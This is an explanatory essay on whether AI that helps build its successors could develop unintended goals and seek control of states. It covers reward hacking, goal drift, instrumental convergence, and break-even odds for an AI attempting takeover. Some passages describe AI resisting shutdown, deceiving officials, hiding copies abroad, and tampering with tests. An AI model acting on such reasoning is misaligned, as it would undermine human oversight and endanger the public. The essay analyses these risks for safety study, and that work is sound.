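# Why an AI that helps build itself might seek control over governments and militaries

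## What the argument says and the terms it uses

AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. According to a two-step argument, this practice could end with an AI system in control of a government or a military. In the first step, a system that takes part in its own development develops goals its makers did not intend. In the second, the system seeks control over governments and militaries because that control would help it reach almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out early versions of the second step in 2008 and 2012. The first step has become more pressing as AI does more of the work of AI research.

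According to the argument, an AI system trained to write software or answer questions might seek control of a state even if it does not value control for its own sake. People can switch a system off, retrain it or cut its supply of computing power, and a state can use law or force to make them do so. A system that aims to finish a task, and can plan far enough ahead, would therefore have a reason to take these powers away from others. It would have the same reason whether the task was curing a disease or running a warehouse.

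In this argument, a system has a "goal", or "wants" something, if an observer can predict its behaviour well by supposing that it picks actions for their results, as one can predict a chess program's moves by supposing that it aims at checkmate. Neither word implies that the system has feelings. Whether AI systems have goals even in this sense is open to dispute. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, notes that many versions of it assume that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be obvious. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sets this objection aside and makes others.

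### Where goals could enter a model

A current language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input text into an output. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts a huge body of text piece by piece, and a training program adjusts the weights after each error. Developers track progress by measuring the prediction error, or loss, which shows how well the raw model can compress the information in text. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts more than others, and training shifts the weights towards whatever earned the higher scores. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and be helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Jared Kaplan is chief science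 officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

Developers choose the text, tasks and scoring used to train a model, but they do not write goals into its weights directly. Any goals it has result from training. Pretraining text contains many examples of people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well can also imitate those people. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies lead to reward, including ones the developers did not intend. After training, a system that works on a task for days also takes in instructions, notes and messages, which can change its behaviour even though its weights stay fixed.

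*Misalignment* is a difference between the goals an AI system acts on and those its makers intended. A house-sitter who takes "keep the place tidy" as permission to throw out the owner's old letters is misaligned with the owner. Philosophers define the term slightly differently. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply it to goals that are undesirable from a human point of view, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour caused by a fault in a system's objectives. On any of these definitions, misalignment comes in degrees. A system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, as Thorstad points out, but it would threaten nobody. For the argument about state power to work, the fault must be much larger. The system must give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighs that loss.

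Two faults in training could produce misalignment. *Reward misspecification* means rewarding a system in training for something that differs from what its makers want. A call centre makes this mistake if it wants customers' problems solved but pays staff for each call they close. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, as staff do when they hang up on callers to close more calls. Thorstad recounts a case of both from AI research. Designers rewarded an agent for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

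In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that fits its training situations but leads to unintended behaviour in new ones. This can happen even when the reward is right. A child praised for a clean plate may learn to finish whatever food is there rather than to eat enough, and the difference shows only at a buffet. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and when there were many keys around, it collected them and ignored the chests.

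*Goal drift* is a shift over time away from the goal people gave a system, which can happen during work, training or self-modification. Someone who takes up running for their health, and two years later runs through an injury to beat a personal best, has drifted in this way.

### Goals that serve other goals

The second step of the argument depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps the agent reach something else. If a person is saving up to visit a sister in Australia, the visit is the final goal and the money is an instrumental one.

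*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals, such as survival, resources and power. For example, good health and savings are useful both to someone who wants to become a surgeon and to someone who wants to become a sailor. In stating the thesis, Bostrom also infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals, but Thorstad disputes this inference. *Power* is an agent's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A person with savings, a passport and a driving licence has more power than a person with none of these.

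*Goal-content integrity* is an agent's instrumental reason to stop anyone from changing its current final goals. For example, a committed vegetarian would refuse hypnosis meant to make them crave steak, because afterward they would eat animals. This reason matters especially for an AI that helps build AI, because it takes part in the process that could change its goals.

*Takeover* means that an AI system, or a group of them, gains control of a state or of humanity and people cannot reverse it. An AI system that resists being removed has not taken over if people can still remove it.

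### Three senses of "self-developed"

*Self-developed AI* is an AI system that helps make itself or its successors. It can do this in three ways, which are like a cook rewriting the kitchen's recipe book, retraining their own palate, or training the cook who will take over.

A system may edit its own instructions, memory or tools. Many AI agents already keep notes from one session to the next or write small programs for later use. These edits don't change the model's weights, and a person can open the files and read what changed.

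A system may change its own weights, for example by writing training examples and then training on them. This changes a vast number of weights, and nobody can tell what the changes mean by reading the numbers. People have to infer what has changed from how the system behaves or from methods that only partly show how it works inside.

A system may also build its successor by writing the training code, picking the data, designing the tasks and scoring the answers for the next model. The goals that matter are then the new model's, and faults in the old model can pass to it through the training material. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable. It also warned, in a passage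 The Decoder quoted, that under full recursive self-improvement occasional misalignment could compound, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control.

### How much of AI development AI does now

AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In August, Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself*). Claude at least collaborated on about 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large chunks under close human direction. It did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

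Anthropic reached the 26% figure by having its own models do the rating. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records of July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, then rated the work on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. These details come from IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, which gives the share for February as under 1%. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the post, Park (2026) says an outside check would need a common method across companies and someone other than Anthropic to validate the judge. Until then, the steep rise since February is better evidence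 than the exact level, because a judge that consistently rates autonomy too high would inflate the figures for both months.

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic believes this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with the best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

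Claude also does research on how to keep AI under control. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model did after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. In June, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in choosing which goals to work on.

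The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks on internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on the benchmark analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AI is therefore very probably speeding up AI development at one leading company, but outsiders cannot yet measure precisely by how much.

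### The argument in six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* breaks the worry into premises that readers can examine one at a time. The short labels below are Thorstad's.

1. Possibility: by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways, at a cost they can afford.
2. Incentives: they will have strong reasons to do so.
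3. Alignment difficulty: aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people, with large effects.
5. Disempowerment: the problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. Catastrophe: that loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

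Carlsmith calls an AI system "powerful and agentic" if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and if it makes and carries out plans using a model of the world. That model must represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining power over people. Carlsmith states each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and gives each a probability.

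The argument about self-developed AI has two steps, the first about alignment difficulty and the second about power-seeking. The first step is that self-development makes alignment harder, because it adds ways for the AI's goals to change and removes people from the process that would catch the change. The second is that the AI might seek power over governments and armies because they are useful. Whether this would lead to disempowerment also matters, since a system might try to take control of a state and fail.

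Thorstad observes that leading defences of the two central premises both rely on instrumental convergence. Defenders of the power-seeking premise say that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. Defenders of the alignment difficulty premise say that it is hard to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A weakness in the instrumental convergence thesis would therefore weaken the case for both premises.

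Other critics doubt that anyone can build systems strong enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Anthropic's figures answer part of that doubt, because they show capable agents at work and a company with strong commercial reasons to use them, but they do not show a system that could defeat a state. Still others reject the catastrophe premise, arguing that a future without humans might not be worse. That dispute is about value and does not affect whether an AI would seek control of a state.

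The argument also concerns only an AI that takes power for itself. A general who uses obedient drones to surround a parliament, or a president who uses AI surveillance to stay in office, may do as much harm, but in these coups the AI serves a person's goal and works as that person intended. Aligning an AI with its user would remove the danger Carlsmith describes but make such coups easier.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the premises. On alignment difficulty, there are informal arguments about training and experiments that look for goal drift. On power-seeking, there are informal arguments about what a state can provide, theorems about idealised agents, and experiments that give models the chance to resist shutdown or gain influence. Recorded incidents also bear on these two premises, but under less controlled conditions than the experiments. On disempowerment, analysts have written scenarios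 of how an AI might come to control a government or an army. Surveys and individual forecasts give probabilities for the whole chain.

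## Arguments about how an AI's goals can depart from its makers' intentions

An AI system could develop unintended goals in four ways. Its makers may reward the wrong thing. It may learn the wrong goal from the right reward. It may start to value something for its own sake that it first pursued only as a means, because training keeps rewarding it. And its goals may drift further from what its makers intended each time it changes itself or trains a successor. This last problem is specific to AI that helps build itself. The other three can occur in any trained model, but they are harder to catch when an AI does some of the checking that people used to do.

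### Rewarding the wrong thing

Reward misspecification is hard to avoid because nobody can write down everything they want from an AI system. Developers instead choose a score that usually rises when the system does what they want, and training reinforces behavior that raises the score even when the developers don't want that behavior.

Thorstad quotes an extreme case imagined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system, one far better than humans at almost every mental task, to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because testing drugs on everyone at once is the fastest way to find a cure. The system does what it was asked to do, but the request left out everything else that people care about.

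The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. MIRI's *The Problem* treats cases like Russell's as failures of *outer alignment*, the task of picking the right goal for an AI. Many goals that are safe for a weak system are dangerous for a strong one, because developers cannot foresee the strategies it will find.

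Developers who check a model's work poorly can also reward lying or cheating without knowing it. Carlsmith points out in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that this may give the model bad motives. In a talk on the same theme, Carlsmith (2025) described a coding model that tampers with the tests of its own work. The scoring program misses the tampering and rewards the model, so the model learns to cheat. Penalties don't always stop misbehaviour. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

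A model that scores its successor's answers will tend to miss mistakes it would have made itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes this as a covariance of errors, because a checker that learned from the same data as the system it checks will probably accept the same plausible falsehood. The target of self-improvement may also leave out the makers' intentions. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-evolving agent's aim as the highest total score over a sequence of tasks. The score measures performance, such as accuracy or completion time. The formula has no separate term for keeping the agent's original goals, so an agent that raised its score by dropping one of those goals would count as improved.

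### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Even a perfect score in training would not guarantee that an AI has the goals its makers intended, because training acts on behaviour and many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* describes this as a problem of degrees of freedom that behaviour does not determine. In a dense forest, for example, an agent that wants a lasting supply of wood may behave just like one that wants to fell trees as fast as possible, but the two behave differently when trees are scarce. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and went on to deforest new environments.

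MIRI calls the task of getting a particular goal into a system at all *inner alignment*, and considers it more fundamental than picking the right goal. It compares the problem mainly to evolution. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it produced people with many desires, including a taste for sweet and fatty food, rather than people who care about passing on their genes above all. That taste once led people to good nutrition but now leads them to junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for the intended goal, which work during training but fail once a more capable system has more options.

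Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, identifies a weakness in the analogy between AI training and natural selection. Natural selection could not make humans value genetic fitness itself, because until recently no human had the concept. A language model, however, learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness during pretraining, before developers begin to reward it for being honest and helpful. Training is therefore more likely to give the model motives based on those concepts. This is not guaranteed, because a model can use the concept of honesty to predict text and still act on a different motive, such as winning approval.

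Testing can rule out many wrong goals, but developers can't safely test how an AI would behave in situations where it could cause a catastrophe. They can train and test it only in situations where it couldn't, and must then rely on its good behaviour carrying over. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes". For example, a government can't hand an AI control of its army to find out whether the AI would give it back. People do sometimes get the step from safe tests to the real thing right on the first try, as they did with the Moon landing, but an AI that was hiding its goals might also try to mislead its developers.

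### When a means becomes an end

Training could turn a means into a goal for an AI, much as a person who starts saving to buy a house may end up a miser who cannot bear to spend. Suppose a model works on thousands of tasks, and in most of them it does better if it first obtains more computing time or wider access to files. Early on, it may seek these resources because it has worked out that the task needs them. But training rewards this behavior whatever the reasoning behind it, so a model that always seeks resources can skip the reasoning. After enough rewards, it may seek resources even when they serve no further purpose.

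Carlsmith says in a talk that an AI might value power for its own sake because training rewarded it for doing so. A small example is an agent that collected keys and ignored chests, even though keys were useful only for opening chests.

An AI that seeks power only as a means to complete a task has no reason to continue once the task is done, or if there is an easier way to do it. An AI that values power for itself would still have a reason to continue in both cases, which is why this mechanism matters to the argument that an AI might seek control over states.

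There is little evidence that this has happened in language models. In some experiments, models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, and Carlsmith considers a drive towards power or survival one possible explanation. But the models may also have been trying to help, finish the task or act out a persona. The mechanism also depends on training tasks that reward taking extra resources. Developers can avoid rewarding this as long as people still design the tasks.

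### Losses that compound over generations

The errors that one version of a self-developed AI passes to the next can arise without an outside attack. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term *endogenous misalignment* for cases in which an agent becomes misaligned through its own updates in response to ordinary users and feedback. For instance, an agent may learn to comply too readily with requests, or turn a shortcut that was useful in one place into an unsafe general habit. Such damage can come through an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow, according to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

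Small departures from the intended goal could add up as each generation of AI helps build the next. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation keeps 98% of what the previous one kept of the goal, and nothing corrects the loss. About 96% of the original goal would remain after two generations (0.98 × 0.98), 67% after 20, and 13% after 100.

The calculation assumes that losses compound, as they do in a photocopy of a photocopy, which is realistic if each model learns its goals from the previous one. If developers instead train every generation from the same human-written text and instructions, each one loses 2% of the original, so the twentieth is as accurate as the first.

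It also assumes that one number can express how much of a goal remains. But a model might keep 98% of its makers' intentions and lose the part about accepting shutdown, or it might lose 30% in matters of taste and stay harmless. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes the Goal Drift Index, a single scale for practical use that combines several signals of change in a model's output. One signal is a shift in vocabulary, which may accompany a shift in values. But a model could change its goals without changing its vocabulary, so a low reading would not prove that its goals were intact.

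The result depends most on the assumption that nothing corrects the loss. Suppose that in each generation, people find and repair a fixed share, *c*, of everything missing so far. If one generation has a share *x* of the intended goal, the next has 0.98*x* + *c*(1 − 0.98*x*). The decline then levels off at *c* / (0.02 + 0.98*c*) instead of continuing towards zero.

| Share of the missing part that people repair in each generation | Left after 20 generations | Left after 100 generations | Long-run level |
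|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 13% | 0% |
| 2% | 73% | 51% | 51% |
| 5% | 79% | 72% | 72% |
| 10% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| 20% | 93% | 93% | 93% |

If people repair just a tenth of the missing part in each generation, about 85% of the goal remains indefinitely. Without any repair, even a much smaller loss per generation would eventually eliminate the goal.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, reach a related result without choosing a rate of loss. They consider a group of AI agents that generate text, select some of it by their own criteria and train on it, with no fresh input from people. They represent human standards as an ideal probability distribution over outputs, π\*, and the agents' weights in round *t* as Θ*ₜ*. Each round depends only on the one before, so a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, applies:

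I(π\*; Θ*ₜ*₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θ*ₜ*)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much the weights reveal about human standards. The inequality means this amount can never rise while the loop stays closed. Similarly, someone who has only a translation of a book cannot recover what the translator left out.

The agents can lose information because they train on a limited sample, and behaviour missing from the sample isn't reinforced. For example, if one kind of careful refusal makes up one output in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 outputs will contain none about 37% of the time.

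Wang and colleagues conclude that safety in a closed system inevitably declines. The inequality alone does not prove this, because it allows the information about human standards to stay constant. It also concerns information rather than motives, so a model could act against human standards even if its weights held a complete record of them. The inequality does show that a closed system cannot regain information about human standards once it is lost. Current AI development is not a closed system, since people still supervise it.

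Human correction of AI may weaken as AI does more of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* models alignment as a race between correction and drift away from what people intended, in which drift grows with the amount of work that people cannot check. Some checks aren't worth the effort, such as auditing every line of a huge AI-written program. Others are impossible because the results take too long to appear.

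Competition between AI systems could also weaken the intended goal, even if every copy were perfect. In Lo and Zhao's evolutionary model, aligned systems use some of their resources to serve people, while self-directed systems use all of theirs to copy themselves. People can favour aligned systems while they control which ones are deployed. Once that control ends, alignment gradually declines unless people keep rewarding it in other ways.

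The same model also includes a force that protects alignment. Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together and may then need people to restore them. If people prefer to restore systems that have helped them, alignment works like insurance. This protection depends on people being able to tell which systems helped and on the AI still needing people, so it weakens as AI systems learn to restore themselves.

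### Why a capable agent might not keep its goals

The idea of drift seems to conflict with another part of the argument, goal-content integrity, which holds that a capable agent has reason to guard its present goals. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, both argued for it. Bostrom considers this reason more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself need not care about any particular copy as long as some future system pursues the same goal. An AI that trains its successor should then take great care to pass its goals on intact, which makes 20 generations of drift look unlikely.

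One answer is that the drift may happen before the AI can guard its goals. A model early in training has no stable goals to guard and no ability to guard them. By the time it can plan ahead, it may already have learned the wrong goal, and guarding that goal would preserve the mistake. MIRI warns that an AI that becomes powerful before it has the right goal will try to stop people from changing it, because almost any new goal looks bad by the standards of the old one. Suppose the systems in the example above went ten generations without correction and then began to guard their goals perfectly. They would stay at about 82% from then on, and the earlier loss would not be repaired.

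An agent may also lack the skill to copy its goals into a successor. It would face much the same difficulties as its own makers did, because it would have to choose rewards, predict how the new model will behave in untested situations and check for hidden faults. If it resisted human correction but could not solve these problems, the loss would continue and nobody would repair it, as in the top row of the table. An agent that understood this might refuse to build a successor. But a model that cares only about finishing its present task has no reason to refuse, since the successor's goals do not affect that task.

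Finally, an agent may change its goals on purpose. Bostrom lists several reasons. An agent might want to become the kind of agent that acts from compassion. It might make promise-keeping a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will make deals with it. It might drop a part of its goals that takes a lot of storage and almost never affects a decision. An agent whose picture of the world changes may also have to restate its goals in new terms, and the new version could leave something out. People also change their goals knowingly. Someone may decide to have a child expecting to love that child for its own sake, even if they don't much like children now.

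Early drift and lack of skill are more relevant to today's models, which did not choose their goals and cannot reliably control what a successor learns. Deliberate change matters more for a hypothetical agent that understands its own goals and can rewrite them. Bostrom's argument does not rule out drift in either case, because it concerns what an agent with settled goals has reason to do, not whether the agent has settled goals or would succeed in keeping them.

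### How large the fault would have to be

Thorstad accepts that some misspecification and misgeneralisation may go undetected, but doubts that they would grow large enough to threaten humanity. On this view, badly chosen rewards are most dangerous for a system that needs its goals as a simple formula, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model refused and explained that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

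Thorstad also argues that misgeneralisation decreases as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations, much as it does in people. A model trained on text about nearly every subject, for example, can explain why it would be a mistake to chase keys for no purpose, as a simple game-playing agent may do. In Thorstad's view, no known case is nearly as severe as the argument requires, and many involve very simple systems.

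The usual reply is that understanding human values differs from acting on them. MIRI argues that a model can answer an ethics test as its developers would like without having human values, just as a successful fraudster understands honesty very well without being honest. The question to GPT-4o was such a test, so the answer shows that the model knew what people would find acceptable. It is much weaker evidence of what a more powerful system would do if it could run the trials.

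This reply doesn't fully answer Thorstad's point about narrowing, which concerns what models do as well as what they write. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic at the time of writing, partly agrees with Thorstad's point. Simple training methods have produced good behaviour that carries over fairly well to new situations. People who treat strange or harmful behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should therefore count good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easier.

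Defenders of the argument also dispute that a small fault does little harm. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that an AI with some human values would not necessarily leave people a share of the future. People would flourish in a world reshaped by a superintelligence only if their flourishing were part of the outcome it most preferred among those it could reach. For example, an AI that valued the sound of human laughter, but not the people who laugh, might be satisfied with recordings. Measured on the scale used in the generations example, such an AI might have kept most of the intended goal.

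Carlsmith accepts this reasoning for an AI that tries as hard as it can to bring about a certain long-term future. If its values are even slightly wrong, the result could be almost worthless to people. But developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to deceive people, escape or seize control. Its safety would depend on its attitude to those actions, not on sharing human hopes for the distant future, so it could tolerate more error. Just as an image classifier can be reliable enough to use even though some odd pictures fool it, an AI whose training went somewhat wrong might sometimes lie or cheat without trying to take over the world.

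Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a system of this kind is a better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. Carlsmith thinks such a system could fail if it has some long-term goals and looks for the nearest route to them that its scruples do not forbid. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AI systems smarter than people, even if it might work.

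Much of the disagreement is about whether future systems will pursue long-term outcomes. MIRI thinks they will. It argues that companies want AI that can do long tasks, and that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same as persistently pursuing a goal. Carlsmith worries that commercial incentives will produce long-term goals by default, but considers this less clear than the trend towards AI agents.

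The four mechanisms explain how a fault could arise and go unnoticed, but Thorstad is right that they do not show it would be large. The reassuring evidence, however, comes mostly from models whose goals people shaped and tested. Broad training reduces misgeneralisation only if someone chooses suitable situations and notices the failures. When an AI helps build itself, the system whose goals are in doubt does more of that work.

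## Why control of a state would serve many different goals

An AI system's goals could be faulty in almost any way, so nobody can list in advance everything a misaligned system might want. But part of its behaviour can still be predicted if, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds, a few means are useful for nearly every goal. The thesis gives such a system a reason to seek control of a government or an army only if that control is one of those means and the system's prospects are good enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

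### The thesis in its original form

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that a machine with a harmless goal can still have reasons to do harm. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other machines. It has these reasons even though its makers never gave it the goal of surviving or stealing.

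Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sorts them into four groups: self-protection, acquiring resources, using them efficiently, and self-improvement. Self-protection includes making copies of oneself and keeping them in different places, so that losing one matters less.

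Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its standard wording, which covers a wide range of situations as well as a wide range of final goals. The 2012 paper discusses five instrumental goals:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal;
- goal-content integrity, the reason to guard present goals against change;
- cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning leads to better decisions;
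- technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning materials and effort into results;
- resource acquisition, because space, energy and matter are useful for almost any project.

Bostrom pairs this with the *orthogonality thesis*, the idea that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have. A system far more intelligent than any person could care only about calculating the digits of pi. If the thesis is right, greater intelligence would make a system better at finding ways to achieve its goals, but would not by itself give it better goals. The thesis concerns only what is possible, not how often developers would end up with a strange goal.

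Neither thesis requires a lust for power. The Roots of Progress, an organisation that studies and promotes technological progress, raises the worry that people who expect a "will to power" in machines are treating them as human. It traces the idea to the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", in which robots revolt and wipe out most of humanity. But the reasoning behind instrumental convergence is more like a person's reasons for filing a tax return, an example Bostrom uses to explain why "drive" is a misleading word. People file their taxes to avoid trouble that would get in the way of other things they want, and few feel any urge to do it.

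### What a state could give an agent, and what it could take away

A state matters to the argument because it holds many of the means that Omohundro and Bostrom list and can also deprive an agent of them. Political power itself is not among Omohundro's four groups or Bostrom's five goals.

| What a state holds | How an agent with almost any goal could use it | How the state could use it against the agent |
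|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Permits, contracts, secrecy, orders that people obey | An order to shut the system down or retrain it |
| Money | Taxes and borrowing to pay for labour and equipment | Funds for inspectors and for rival systems |
| Energy | New power plants and priority on the grid | Cutting off a data centre's electricity |
| Computing power | Public machines and influence over who gets chips | Seizing the hardware the system runs on |
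| Force | Guards for its facilities and the means to compel others | A raid on a data centre, or an air strike |

The entries in the middle column give an agent a motive to gain resources, and those in the right-hand column give it a motive to remove a threat. Bostrom mentions both motives but doesn't apply them to states. An agent that wanted only to calculate pi would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals.

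An agent can have a reason to seek more resources without having a reason to resist shutdown or replacement, and vice versa. Suppose a system runs a warehouse and already has all the electricity and computing power it can use. It would gain nothing from a national budget, but it might still have a reason to stop a regulator who plans to replace it. A system that designs as many medicines as possible could use a country's laboratories and tax revenue even if nobody had considered switching it off.

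The motives also call for different kinds of control. To remove a threat, an agent only has to prevent certain decisions. It might deceive the few officials who could order a shutdown, and a government that couldn't act would serve its purpose as well as one that obeyed it. To use a state's resources, it needs tax offices, power stations and supply lines to keep running, along with the people who operate them, at least until machines can do those jobs. Wrecking the country would therefore harm an agent that wanted only its resources. An agent trying to remove a threat may also face a deadline. If it expects to be retrained next month and wants to keep its goals, it has to act before then.

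Control of a state is useful for many goals, but other ways to reach them are often easier or safer. A system could earn money to rent more computing power. Omohundro lists trade first among the ways a system might get resources that belong to others, ahead of manipulation, theft, domination and murder. A system that fears shutdown could hide copies of itself in another country, or work so well that nobody wants to switch it off. Seizing a government could also create new threats, because other countries have armies too. Bostrom accepts that the presence of similarly powerful agents complicates the case for grabbing resources, in ways that people do not yet fully understand.

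### Carlsmith's conditions

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith admits that some of his earlier work left the idea of instrumental convergence too vague. An agent can have some reason to seek power but stronger reasons not to. The essay therefore sets out three groups of conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in harmful ways that people did not intend.

The first group concerns agency. The system must be able to plan, and its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model can fail this test even if it writes excellent plans, because its output may not come from weighing results. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers must include some that involve seeking power.

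The system must also have a motive. It must care at least a little about causing certain outcomes in the world, and care about them over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Most ways of gaining control of a government would take far longer than that, so a system that cares only about today's task has little reason to try.

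The conditions on incentives require that, from the system's own point of view, its best plan for seeking power beats its best plan without it. Carlsmith illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on those odds and on four attitudes:

- satisfaction, or how much she likes her present job and salary;
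- ambition, or how much she wants $10 million if she must then live on the run under a false name;
- inhibition, or how much she dislikes the lying and stealing involved;
- failure aversion, or how much she fears getting caught.

Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet the conditions on agency and motivation, or come close. Existing agents meet many of them. The required time horizon is harder to judge, since many useful tasks are short. Carlsmith is much less sure whether the incentives would favour seeking power, even for a superintelligent system.

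### When an attempt would be worth the risk

Suppose an agent gets 0.6 of what it wants by cooperating with people, 1 if it takes control of a state, and 0 if it tries and fails. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, so the agent does better by trying only if *p* is above 0.6. If cooperation gives it 0.98 of what it wants, *p* must be above 0.98. Carlsmith's employee would keep her job if she valued the outcomes as in the first case, because her even chance of success is below 0.6.

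Failure can be worse than getting nothing, and an agent may dislike the act itself. Let *C* be the value of cooperation, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *k* the agent's aversion to what it would have to do, a cost it bears whether or not it succeeds. With success still worth 1 before that cost, the agent should try only if

*p* > (*C* + *k* − *F*) / (1 − *F*)

| Agent's situation | *C* | *F* | *k* | Chance of success must exceed |
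|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does fairly well under human control | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Does very well under human control | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Does fairly well and fears failure | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | 80% |
| Does fairly well and dislikes the act | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Does very well and slightly dislikes the act | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 | Impossible (101%) |
| Expects people to shut it down soon | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

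*C* is close to 1 when an agent has a bounded goal, meaning one it can achieve almost completely with limited means, such as making exactly 32 paperclips. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values each one equally, could have a much lower *C*. If it could make a million under human control and a billion with a country's industry, *C* would be 0.001, and any chance of success above 0.1% would justify an attempt to take control.

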